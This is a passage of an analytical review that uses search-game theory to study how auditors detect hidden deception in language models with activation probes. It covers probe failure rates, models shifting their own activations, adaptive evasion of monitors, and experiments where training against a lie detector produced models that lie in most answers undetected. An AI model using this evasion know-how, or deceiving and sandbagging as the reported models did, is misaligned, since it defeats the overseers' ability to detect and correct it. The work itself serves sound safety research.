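| 3.59 | 10.95 | 4.59 |

Tripling seems like a good choice for a searcher who isn't sure her draw will stay secret. She does about 1% worse if it does and about 9% better if it leaks.

A tip about the target's side calls for a similar compromise, since the hider may have planted it. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out the best plans that favor the suggested side. One plan halves the trips to the other side and uses a growth factor of about 3.78. Its expected factor is about 3.17 if the tip is right and 7.44 if it is wrong.

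The hider doesn't need to see the whole draw in advance if he can delay choosing a place. He watches the searcher until her total walk to a spot just past one of her old turning points would already be nearly nine times the spot's distance from the start, then hides there. The proof above shows that such a moment always comes, however she makes her choices. Tossing new coins as she goes doesn't protect her, because he decides only after seeing how they fell.

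### The general result for online algorithms

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) proves a similar result for a much wider class of problems. An online algorithm receives requests one at a time and must answer each before it gets the next. A typical example is a computer whose fast memory holds K pages of data. When a program needs a page that isn't there, the computer has to load it and choose a page to drop. Performance is again measured by a ratio, here the number of loads divided by the fewest possible if all the requests were known beforehand.

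How much randomness helps depends on what the opponent who makes the requests can see. The paper defines three opponents, all of whom know the algorithm and its probabilities:

- The oblivious opponent writes out the entire list of requests before the algorithm makes its first move.
- The adaptive online opponent chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones. It also has to answer its own requests as it goes, and those answers set the cost against which the algorithm is measured.
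- The adaptive offline opponent sees the same answers, but the comparison is with the lowest possible cost for the complete list, worked out at the end.

The theorem is that if a randomized algorithm guarantees a factor against every adaptive offline opponent, then some deterministic algorithm guarantees the same factor. So randomness brings no advantage here, even though the opponent doesn't see future coin tosses. It sees the algorithm's rules and past answers, and it learns about past coin tosses only what those answers reveal.

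To prove this, Ben-David and colleagues treat the problem as a turn-based game in which the opponent makes requests and the algorithm answers them. If the opponent had a strategy that pushed the cost above the promised factor whatever the answers were, it would beat every deterministic algorithm. It would then also beat every randomized one, since a randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. But the theorem starts from a randomized algorithm that stays within that factor, so the opponent has no such strategy. Every request therefore has an answer that still leaves the opponent without a winning strategy, and a deterministic algorithm that always gives such an answer stays within the factor.

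The argument applies only when there are finitely many possible answers and a limit on how many requests an opponent can make. A searcher on a line has infinitely many possible turning points, so the theorem doesn't cover her directly, although the same result holds for her against a hider who waits and watches. The theorem also shows only that a deterministic algorithm exists, not that it can be computed. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Deng and Mahajan found a problem that a computable randomized algorithm solves perfectly but no computable deterministic algorithm solves within any fixed factor of the optimum.

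The factors can be far larger in paging than on the line. With room for 100 pages, no deterministic algorithm guarantees a factor below 100, while the best randomized one achieves about 5.2 against an oblivious opponent. An adaptive offline opponent can force the simple method of dropping a page at random to a factor of about 519, far worse than deterministic play. Like the road plan with a growth factor of 3.59, this method is a poor choice against an opponent who learns the plan or the moves.

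However, the theorem applies to hiding only in a limited way, because the algorithm in these problems sees each request before it answers, while a searcher doesn't see where the hider has gone. If the hider has to commit to a place before the searcher's next coin toss, that toss can still help her even if he has watched every earlier one, which matters most when he can move.

### A hider who moves

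Suppose the hider in the earlier game, with n boxes and detection probability q in each, can change boxes between looks. If he knows which box the searcher will open next, he avoids it and she never finds him. If he has seen all her past looks but doesn't know the next one, she can choose a box at random each time, and every look succeeds with probability q/n wherever he is. The search then takes n/q looks on average. He can keep the average from being lower by moving to a random box after every look, so n/q is the value of the game.

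A hider who stays put lasts n/q − (n − 1)/2 looks. With ten boxes, moving therefore adds 4.5 looks to the search, whatever q is. With perfect detection, this nearly doubles the search, from 5.5 looks to 10. At q = 0.1, it lengthens the search only from 95.5 looks to 100, because a miss with such a poor detector gives little information about where he is.

Isaacs posed the most famous game with a moving hider in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. A princess and a monster are in a completely dark room whose shape they both know. The monster moves at a fixed speed and catches the princess when he comes within a small distance of her. She can move as she likes, and the payoff is the time until he catches her.

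The problem stayed open until Gal solved it in the late 1970s. His princess goes to a random point, waits there, and then goes to another random point chosen independently of the first. If her waits are too short, she risks walking into the monster too often, and if they are too long, he can search the room systematically as though she were fixed. Gal's monster divides the room into narrow rectangles, picks one at random, searches it, and then picks another independently.

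In a room that is large compared with the capture distance, the search takes about twice as long as it would if the princess couldn't move. Let T be the time, in minutes, that the monster needs to sweep the whole room once. If she stays at a random point, he finds her after T/2 on average. If she keeps moving to new random points, the part he has already swept is as likely to contain her as any other part of the same size. His chance of finding her in the next minute therefore stays at about 1/T, which makes the average search time about T.

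Small changes to the room make the game surprisingly hard. If the monster starts at a random end of a corridor of length 2 and walks to the other, a princess who can't move lasts 1 unit of time on average, wherever she is. A mobile princess can wait in the middle until just before he could arrive, then run to a random end. He catches her after 1 unit if she runs toward him and after 2 if she runs away, so she lasts 3/2 on average. People assumed that this was the value of the game until *The “Princess and Monster” game on an interval* showed that a more elaborate search cuts the time by about 8.6%. Among networks of corridors, only the circle had a full solution when that paper appeared.

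Once the hider moves to a random box, each of the n boxes again has probability 1/n of containing the hider, so knowing which boxes were empty before the move no longer helps the searcher.

Finding nothing is still evidence that there is no hider, but it is weaker evidence if he can move. Suppose the probability that he exists is 0.2 and the searcher opens each of ten boxes once, with perfect detection. If he can't move, finding nothing lowers that probability to zero. If he moves to a random box after each look, he escapes all ten looks with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35, and the probability that he exists is still about 0.08 after she finds nothing. If he knows that she never opens a box twice, he can do better by moving into the first box as soon as she has closed it. Only her first look can then catch him, so the other nine provide no further evidence and the probability falls only to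 about 0.18.

### Learning and moving in a language model

An auditor of a language model who publishes her probe reveals part of her search plan. If she publishes only a method for drawing probes and conversations at random, and waits to draw them until the model is final, the developer has to commit to a model before seeing the draw, like the oblivious opponent.

Repeated verdicts can gradually reveal which probe the searcher drew. An attacker who can submit successive versions and learn whether each one triggered the alarm is adaptive even if he never sees the probe. Experiments on activation monitors are needed to measure how much he can learn this way. Training on a probe's score has a similar effect without an attacker, because each update to the model depends on how the probe scored earlier versions. Drawing a new probe after each version is final would preserve some of the searcher's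 advantage, whereas reusing the same probe lets information about it accumulate.

A hidden goal's representation can shift after the search, which corresponds to the hider moving in a search game. Further training may change the pattern of activations that goes with the goal, and a probe fitted to the old pattern would then miss it. The auditor's result is still evidence about the version she tested, but she can't use it to rule out places in the new one. If the developer changes the model after every audit, she needs to recheck the places where she found nothing last time.

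All of this assumes that a look in the right place has a decent chance of finding the hider. If he has one place where he can't be detected, he doesn't need to know the plan or move, and keeping the draw secret doesn't help the searcher find him. Even when he can be detected everywhere, a low minimum detection probability can lengthen the search far more than a leak. On the line, a leaked draw makes the search about twice as long. With ten boxes and a moving hider, lowering the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.05 in every box lengthens the average search from 20 looks to 200, even if the searcher keeps every draw secret.

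## Activation monitors and models that change what the monitor reads

The box games take every detection probability as given. For a language model, someone has to measure these probabilities, which is easiest when the model does not try to hide.

### Detection when nothing is hiding

The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed weight, adds up the products and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted the weights using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and simple role-play. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety test. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered the alarm, the probe caught 95–99%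 of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

Their probe also had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Papers often lead with this number, but a probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979, within the range above. It catches 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag a third of all harmless cases, while an alarm has to work at thresholds that flag very few. An auditor who starts with a probability of 0.2 that a run is deceptive, and sees no alarm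 at the 1% setting, should still put it at about 0.17.

That probe is also limited because it used activations from a different model than the one that was deceptive. Google's Gemini produced the deceptive runs, and GLM-4.7-Flash produced the activations as it processed the record of each run. This approach is useful when an auditor has no access to the suspect model's internals, but the probe can detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash represents about the record. It misses anything Gemini represented that left no trace in the text.

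A probe that works on one model may fail on another, even when it reads the right activations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes auditors looking for models that deliberately underperform. On one model, Cedar, deception probes gave strongly elevated scores across many tests. On another, Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had been given its password. Harmless distractor behaviours also triggered the probes, and the auditors found no clean way to correct for this. Although they had checked the probes on held-out examples beforehand, they were still largely unsure whether the probes had picked up the right thing.

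### What happens when the inputs shift

The most detailed public figures come from probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at Google DeepMind. The probes monitor the user, and Gemini itself has no reason to hide anything. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and short conversations, because training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on other kinds of input.

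The table gives the share of attacks that three detectors missed. The averaging probe is a linear probe that takes the mean score over all tokens. The window probe averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. The last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary text classifier.

| Input | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
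|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because it gives every token equal weight. The long test prompts were mostly harmless code, and comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a 90-token request accounts for one ten-thousandth of the tokens, so even a very high score on the request barely changes the average.

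Keeping only the highest-scoring token solves this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the alarm. A harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens then triggers it 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens triggers it 59% of the time. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built this way caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The window probe flagged 1.2% of those harmless prompts, and the team selected it for further tests because its overall error was significantly lower than that of four baseline probes.

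Averaged over the five rows, the window probe catches about 83% of attacks. An attacker who knows the table would use the kind of input in the last row, where the probe catches only 57.5%. Against the averaging probe, he would use long prompts, where that probe catches less than 1%. He is like the hider in a search game who chooses the place that is hardest to search, but here the detection probabilities are measured instead of invented. Detection could also fall below 57.5%, which is only the lowest figure among the five kinds of input tested. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

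Adding a second detector to the probe helps somewhat. In one test, the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. Together they made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Because the probe reads activations and Gemini reads text, evading both requires changing both the activations and the text.

### Can a model control its own activations?

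The tests above would not stop a model from changing its activations if it could. Whether models can do this is a separate question from whether they would, and researchers have studied the first question by asking models to change their activations.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which a person watches a live measure of her own brain activity, such as a fear score, and learns to raise or lower it. The language-model version starts with a list of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 based on the model's own activations along one chosen direction. The model must infer the direction from these examples alone.

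The model then has to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would get a given label, or shift its activations toward a label while the experimenters dictate the sentence. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could do all three to some extent. They did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as moral versus immoral, or accounted for much of the variation in the activations. Larger models had more control. Models shifted their activations much less when the sentence was dictated than when they chose their own words.

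The experiment measured control by how far apart the activations were under the two instructions. But a model can get a high "moral" score by writing about helping people, which requires no access to its own activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback* and extend it to sentences the experimenters supply. After reading many labelled examples, the model may prepare a sentence of the requested kind, and this preparation may show up in its activations even though the experimenters supply different words.

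Their own test omits the examples. The model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns, sees a score between 0 and 100 after each, and has to raise the score without being told what it measures. In some sessions the score rises toward one end of a probe's scale, in others toward the opposite end, and in the rest it is random. The probe's output often drifted upward in all three conditions, so without the comparison it would have looked as if the model were controlling it.

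Of 120 statistical tests, half on the probe and half on the model's own description of the sentence, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction. The effects were small, less than half a standard deviation. Sentences about sentiment produced 24 of the 45 significant results, while true or false statements, the closest of the three kinds to what a lie detector is meant to detect, produced 8.

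A small effect on a probe's scores can still matter near the alarm threshold. Suppose the scores of deceptive responses follow a bell curve and the model lowers them all by half a standard deviation. A probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses would then catch about 87%, while a weaker probe that caught 50% would catch about 31%, so the same shift helps the model more against the weaker probe.

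*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have special access to their own activations. One model wrote sentences, and either its own activations or another model's determined the score. A model with special access should move its own score further than an equally competent outside model could. Google's Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points after 20 turns, on a scale where 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. But it moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, so it was probably just good at working out which sentences scored well.

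With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control over the score. For the other three, the score differed by at most 2 points between the instruction to raise it and the instruction to lower it. Baldelli and colleagues then replaced the arbitrary scores with safety monitors and had eight models repeat sentences that the monitors would flag. One model learned to raise a monitor's score, but none learned to lower it, as a model would need to do to avoid detection. Telling the models how the score worked made them do worse, and letting them reason first didn't help.

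### Control by name

Models do much better when the instruction names a concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He then measured how closely the activations during copying resembled the pattern he had already found for that word.

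Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward had about the same effect as an instruction, while text that merely mentioned the word in a positive or negative way had a much weaker effect or none. In most models, the word stayed above its normal level even after the instruction not to think about it. The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in less capable models, so the ability to control the representation doesn't simply grow with capability.

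Lindsey criticises Ji-An and colleagues for much the same reasons as Aoki and colleagues do, and concedes that his own experiment has a similar weakness. A model told to think about aquariums may be preparing to write about them. He tried to reduce this problem by making clear that the model should not write about them. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the word's representation also faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

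To hide without instructions, a model would also have to notice what its activations contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested this by inserting a concept's pattern into a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and the paper reports no false alarms from the production models in 100 trials without an insertion. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) relays the objection that the models may only be detecting an anomaly, since they can't reliably tell tampering with their activations from tampering with their input. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a repeat of the test on open models, where the results were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, though some evidence of introspection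 remained after controls.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the copying experiment on 25 open-weight models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. Every model could strengthen a named concept, and most could bring it back down to about its level when the concept wasn't mentioned. The models' overall control scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored highest, and within most families the newer models scored lower. No model could confine a change to a particular layer.

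Linear probes were tested on nine of these models at a 1% false positive rate. For most of the models, the probes caught almost all the cases in which the model had to think about a concept, but only 5–21% of those in which it had to suppress the concept. Other kinds of activation monitor showed the same pattern.

This may be because the models stopped representing the concept, rather than because they evaded the probes. They were copying unrelated sentences and had no need for the concept, which was something like "bread". If a model really does stop representing bread, the probe is correct not to fire, and there is no obfuscated representation to find. A model that tells a lie, by contrast, can hardly stop representing whatever makes it a lie. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are simple and safe, and that deception may be harder to control. The probes also still detected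 the concept well above the 1% rate expected by chance, which suggests that suppression was incomplete in any case.

In another experiment, Gemma 3 27B could keep a named concept active while factoring polynomials, even when the problems were hard enough that it got only 11% right. The effect weakened as the problems became harder. Thinking about the concept didn't lower the model's accuracy. This shows that a model can keep an extra concept active with little effect on its performance, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can hide a concept that the task depends on.

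Nobody deliberately taught these models such control. In two models from the Olmo family, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the overall score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end. The control is also coarse and mostly in the deeper half of the network. Kowalski and colleagues therefore suggest placing probes at depths where models have little control. In a search game, this means searching where the hider can't easily lower the probability of detection.

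### When somebody optimises against the monitor

An attacker or a training process that can try repeatedly is a stronger opponent than a model that follows an instruction within one conversation. Bailey and colleagues report in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that monitors that catch ordinary attacks can fail against an adversary that optimises against them, although on a complex task the evasion also reduced the model's performance.

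A model that can change what an activation monitor reads removes the assumption that the hider can't change the detection probability of his hiding place. The loss of performance is more encouraging. If every way of evading a monitor made a model noticeably worse at the behaviour in question, an auditor could start to argue for a minimum probability of detection. But a loss of performance on one task, from the known evasion, is far from enough to show that.

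In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner found that monitors that use the whole response still worked where monitors that score single tokens failed.

In a box game, the detection probability depends only on the box, so it is the same for every searcher. With an activation monitor, it depends on the model, the detector and whatever the model has adapted to. An auditor can therefore improve her chance of detection by changing the detector, which a box-game searcher cannot do. But the detector designs that held up did so against the particular attempts that Gupta and Jenner made, so their success is the same kind of evidence as seven successes on seven planted behaviours.

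*Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness et al., 2025) weakens the case for choosing a probe at random. It finds that a model's evasion can carry over to monitors that weren't used in its training.

Suppose an auditor has ten probes, each with a recall of 0.9, and a model adapts to three of them, cutting their recall to 0.05. If the other seven are unaffected, picking a probe at random gives her an expected recall of about 0.65. If the adaptation carries over fully to the other seven, her recall is 0.05 whichever probe she picks. Picking the probe at random and in secret therefore protects her only to the extent that the probes fail independently. Running all ten doesn't help much either if they all miss the same cases.

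Keenan and colleagues reported in September 2026 that a monitor's past verdicts can help a hider evade it, so each verdict the hider learns weakens the protection of a secret draw. A monitor reveals its verdict when it blocks a response on the spot. Passing suspicious responses to a reviewer without alerting the hider reveals less, but a harmful response may get through before the reviewer acts.

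In the neurofeedback experiments, the models saw 30 scores in a row and still couldn't lower the monitor's reading, but their sentence and weights were fixed. An opponent who can choose the words, or whose training continues between verdicts, has far more ways to lower the reading.

### What the experiments leave open

In all four of these studies, researchers attacked the models or deliberately trained them to evade detection. The results help to estimate how far the detection probability can fall when somebody works at lowering it, but not how often a model would lower it without such pressure. The studies of instructed control don't estimate that frequency either, because someone asked the model to do it each time.

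Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, could describe cases of a model hiding its internal states outside the laboratory. Kowalski and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 as an example of activation probes used as safeguards, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 for using probes and related tools to study whether a model recognises tests. They cite neither card as a report of a model hiding its internal states.

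A missed alarm would count as such a case only if evidence other than the monitor's output, such as the model's actions, showed that the model was deceiving. The same monitor would also have to catch similar deception when the model had no reason to hide it. Otherwise, the miss could be an ordinary failure, like the averaging probe's failure on long prompts. The developer would also have to rule out that training had unintentionally selected for low scores.

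A system card that reports no case of a model concealing its internal states from a monitor is stronger evidence against concealment if the developer had another way to detect it, because a monitor that the model had evaded would also have found nothing.

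## Training a model against a lie detector

An auditor can run a lie detector on a finished model without changing the model, but a developer can also use the detector's verdicts in training to make the model less likely to repeat whatever was flagged. This can reward undetected lies as well as honesty, even if the model never intends to hide anything (see section 1).

### How selection produces hiding

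In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Suppose a lie adds 1 to the score and an alarm from the detector subtracts 2. A lie that the detector catches then scores −1, a lie that it misses scores +1, and an honest response scores 0.

Suppose 90% of a model's responses are honest, 8% are lies the detector catches and 2% are lies it misses. Each round of training multiplies the weight of missed lies by 1.5, halves the weight of caught lies and leaves the weight of honest responses unchanged. After two rounds, the share of lies has fallen from 10% to under 7%, and the developer might reasonably think the method is working. By the tenth round, more than half of the responses are lies, and the detector flags almost none of them.

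Here the model already told some lies that the detector missed, and telling them cost it nothing. More generally, let q be the probability that the detector catches a lie and h the cost of hiding it, for instance in worse answers. A lie then nets

1 − 2q − h.

| | Detection probability q | Cost of hiding h | Net payoff of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Cheap hiding | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
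| Expensive hiding | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Honesty is the better strategy in the first and third rows. If hiding lowers q to 0.1, lying is better whenever hiding reduces the model's reward by less than 0.8, however good the detector was at the start.

The developer could try a harsher penalty. Suppose the penalty for an alarm is c instead of 2, and honest responses trigger false alarms with probability r. Lying then beats honesty by 1 − c(q − r) − h. With q = 0.1, r = 0.01 and h = 0, any penalty above about 11 makes honesty the better strategy. But the necessary penalty grows without limit as q approaches r, and no penalty works if hidden lies trigger the alarm no more often than honest answers do. Here too, the developer needs a guaranteed minimum detection rate for hidden lies, and it must be higher than the false positive rate.

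### Cundy and Gleave's experiment

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured whether training makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector when undetected lies receive a higher reward than the truth. Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts given to an assistant, a user's question about them, and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

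Developers commonly train chatbots on the preferences of labellers, who choose the better of two answers. Cundy and Gleave imagine cheap labellers who prefer a lie when they don't notice it, and expensive labellers who always notice. The expensive labellers check 5% of the data, which is enough to fit a linear probe as a lie detector. The cheap labellers label the rest, except that any answer that triggers the detector goes to an expensive labeller.

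A formula simulated both kinds of labeller. It assigned a value of 1 to a truthful answer, −1 to a caught lie and 2 to an undetected lie, then converted these values into the probability that a labeller would prefer one answer to another. The formula gives a probability of about 73% that a labeller prefers an undetected lie to a truthful answer, and about 12% that they prefer a caught lie to a truthful answer, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 5%.

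The detector played no other part in the training, and it read the activations of the original model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model in training could therefore evade the detector only through the wording of its answers, not by changing its own activations.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the finished pairs of answers, without having it write any itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The model then writes eight answers to each prompt, and the update makes the answers that the reward model scores above the group's average more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

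GRPO produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers when the detector caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when it caught 95%. Deception rose abruptly, to above 85%, once recall fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, deception stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall and rose only gradually as the detector got worse. Before any of this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers, often because it had been given background facts in which outsiders were forcing it to lie.

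GRPO made the model lie almost all the time, even though the detector had a recall of 57%. That recall should have been high enough to make lying less rewarding than telling the truth if the model couldn't influence which lies the detector caught. With recall q, the average reward for a random lie is 2 − 3q, which is less than the truth's reward of 1 when q exceeds one third. At q = 0.57, it is only 0.29. But the model's lies were overwhelmingly of the kind that the detector missed, rather than a random sample.

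### Accuracy, exploration and drift

A more accurate detector lowers the average value of a lie and leaves fewer missed lies in the data for the reward model to learn from. Cundy and Gleave tested how much the second effect matters by training a stronger reward model directly on the true values of the answers. With this reward model, GRPO produced an honest model only when the detector's recall was about 15 percentage points higher than with the weaker one. When the detector's recall fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose from about 35% to about 55%, while the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's better recognition of lies fully explains the increase in deception.

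They expect larger models to learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. But detectors also improve as the model gets larger, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. In training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, deception showed no clear trend with model size.

Recall also depends on where the developer sets the alarm threshold. The detector caught about 91% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 68% at 0.1%. Each false alarm wastes an expensive label, and the stricter threshold avoids 540 of them for every 60,000 truthful answers. But it also lowers recall from the range where GRPO produced honest models to the range where it produced deceptive ones.

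Dropping the expensive labellers and penalising every flagged answer saves far more labels, about 48,600 in a typical setup. In early results this worked about as well as the original scheme when the detector's recall was between 80% and 90%, but deception rose again above 90%. Raising recall that far makes the detector flag many truthful answers, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalising these gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

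The difference between GRPO and DPO comes mainly from exploration. Under GRPO, the model tries new answers and gets a score for each, so training can find the lies that score well. Under DPO, the model trains on one fixed pair of answers per question and learns little beyond how often labellers prefer lies in general. This makes DPO safer here, but methods that explore usually produce better models, so developers have a reason to choose them.

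The third factor is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. GRPO maximises

reward − β × divergence,

where the divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability and grows as they come apart. In the payoff model, this penalty adds to the cost of hiding h whenever the hidden lies are unlike anything the reference model would write. With a recall of about 70% and β below 0.05, some 90% of answers were undetected lies, and a larger β brought deception down toward zero. At a recall of about 90% the penalty mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. Cundy and Gleave aren't sure that a penalty of this strength is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β.

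The model that lied 93% of the time also did not fully evade the detector. Almost all of its answers scored below the alarm threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. An auditor could have caught those by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

The exact point at which GRPO starts producing deceptive models probably depends on the dataset, and Cundy and Gleave used only one. Their detector was also trained on the same kind of examples it was later used on, which made its task easier. They recommend a detector with recall above 90%, training methods that don't explore, a strong drift penalty, and additional monitors that aren't used in training.

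### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), he worries that models may learn to evade the tools auditors rely on without behaving any better.

A made-up example shows the drawback of training against a detector. As in section 1, a detector with a recall of 0.9 that finds nothing lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 0.2 to about 0.024. Suppose the developer trains against the detector first, which makes most of the would-be deceptive models honest and lowers the probability to 0.05, but the remaining deceptive models all evade the detector. Running the detector afterwards adds no information, so the probability stays at 0.05. Although training removed three quarters of the deception,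 this is about twice the probability after a clean result on the untrained model. However, the untrained model would have failed the audit 18% of the time, and the developer would then have needed another way to fix it.

Some experiments from 2026 suggest that a detector can remain useful after a model is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, used probe scores directly as a training signal, along with a drift penalty. When the probe stayed fixed, its penalty fell to zero but the model went on complying with harmful requests, which is the outcome Mowshowitz warns about.

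When they refitted the probe after every update, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, became more honest. Its score on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Its general abilities held up. Newly fitted linear probes could still separate honest from dishonest text after training, with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

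This result is surprising because one might expect refitting the probe to do more damage than keeping it fixed. A model can evade a fixed probe while remaining readable by a new one, but if every new probe is added to the training, continued pressure might favour representations that no simple probe can read. The honesty training lasted only 30 steps, so it provides little evidence about the effects of longer training. The new probes were also tested mainly on examples from existing datasets. Those tests show that the model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text, but not that the probes can catch the lies it still tells. On the honesty test itself, linear probes reached an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 afterwards.

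Models trained against harmfulness complied less often, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of the time, and a large share of their responses was disrupted text. A probe's score penalizes what the model should avoid but doesn't specify what it should write instead.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false factual claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and further probes reward good retractions and corrections. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward. The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and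 the rest came from inserting its corrections into the text.

The reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but say this might change with more optimisation. Developers will be tempted to train against probes because it saves money. Computing the rewards with probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large model with web search as the judge.

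Cundy and Gleave's detector also read a frozen copy, so that doesn't explain why their results differed. The incentives were different, however. Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as a truthful answer. Prasad and colleagues didn't reward claims for being false, and a model that didn't know the right answer could earn a good score by retracting. The honesty training of Qwen3-14B didn't reward lying either. These successes are therefore most relevant when the rest of the training neither rewards nor penalizes lying. A developer who adds a detector because human raters reward convincing lies is training under incentives like those in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

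How the signal is used in training also seems to matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that toxicity stayed easier to detect when a probe supplied the preferences for DPO than when an ordinary text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz consider probes better suited to labelling preferences than to penalising the model directly. In their experiments, newly fitted probes consistently recovered high accuracy. But toxicity is visible in the text, and they leave open whether the result extends to behaviour that is hard to detect from a model's output.

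Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in this question. In the Goodfire essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath accepts that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool it. He proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools would have to use little compute because they run constantly, while the tests could be slow and thorough because a model needs them only once, before release. McGrath calls this and similar solutions hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

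### What a held-out detector is worth

A held-out detector, which isn't used in training, can recover much of the lost evidence if it doesn't miss the same lies as the training detector.

Suppose each of the two detectors catches 90% of lies before training. Training then removes only the lies that the first detector catches. The held-out detector's recall on the remaining lies depends on how often both detectors missed the same lie before training. The table continues the example above, in which training lowered the probability of deception to 0.05.

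| Lies that both detectors missed before training | Held-out recall on surviving lies | Probability of deception after no alarm |
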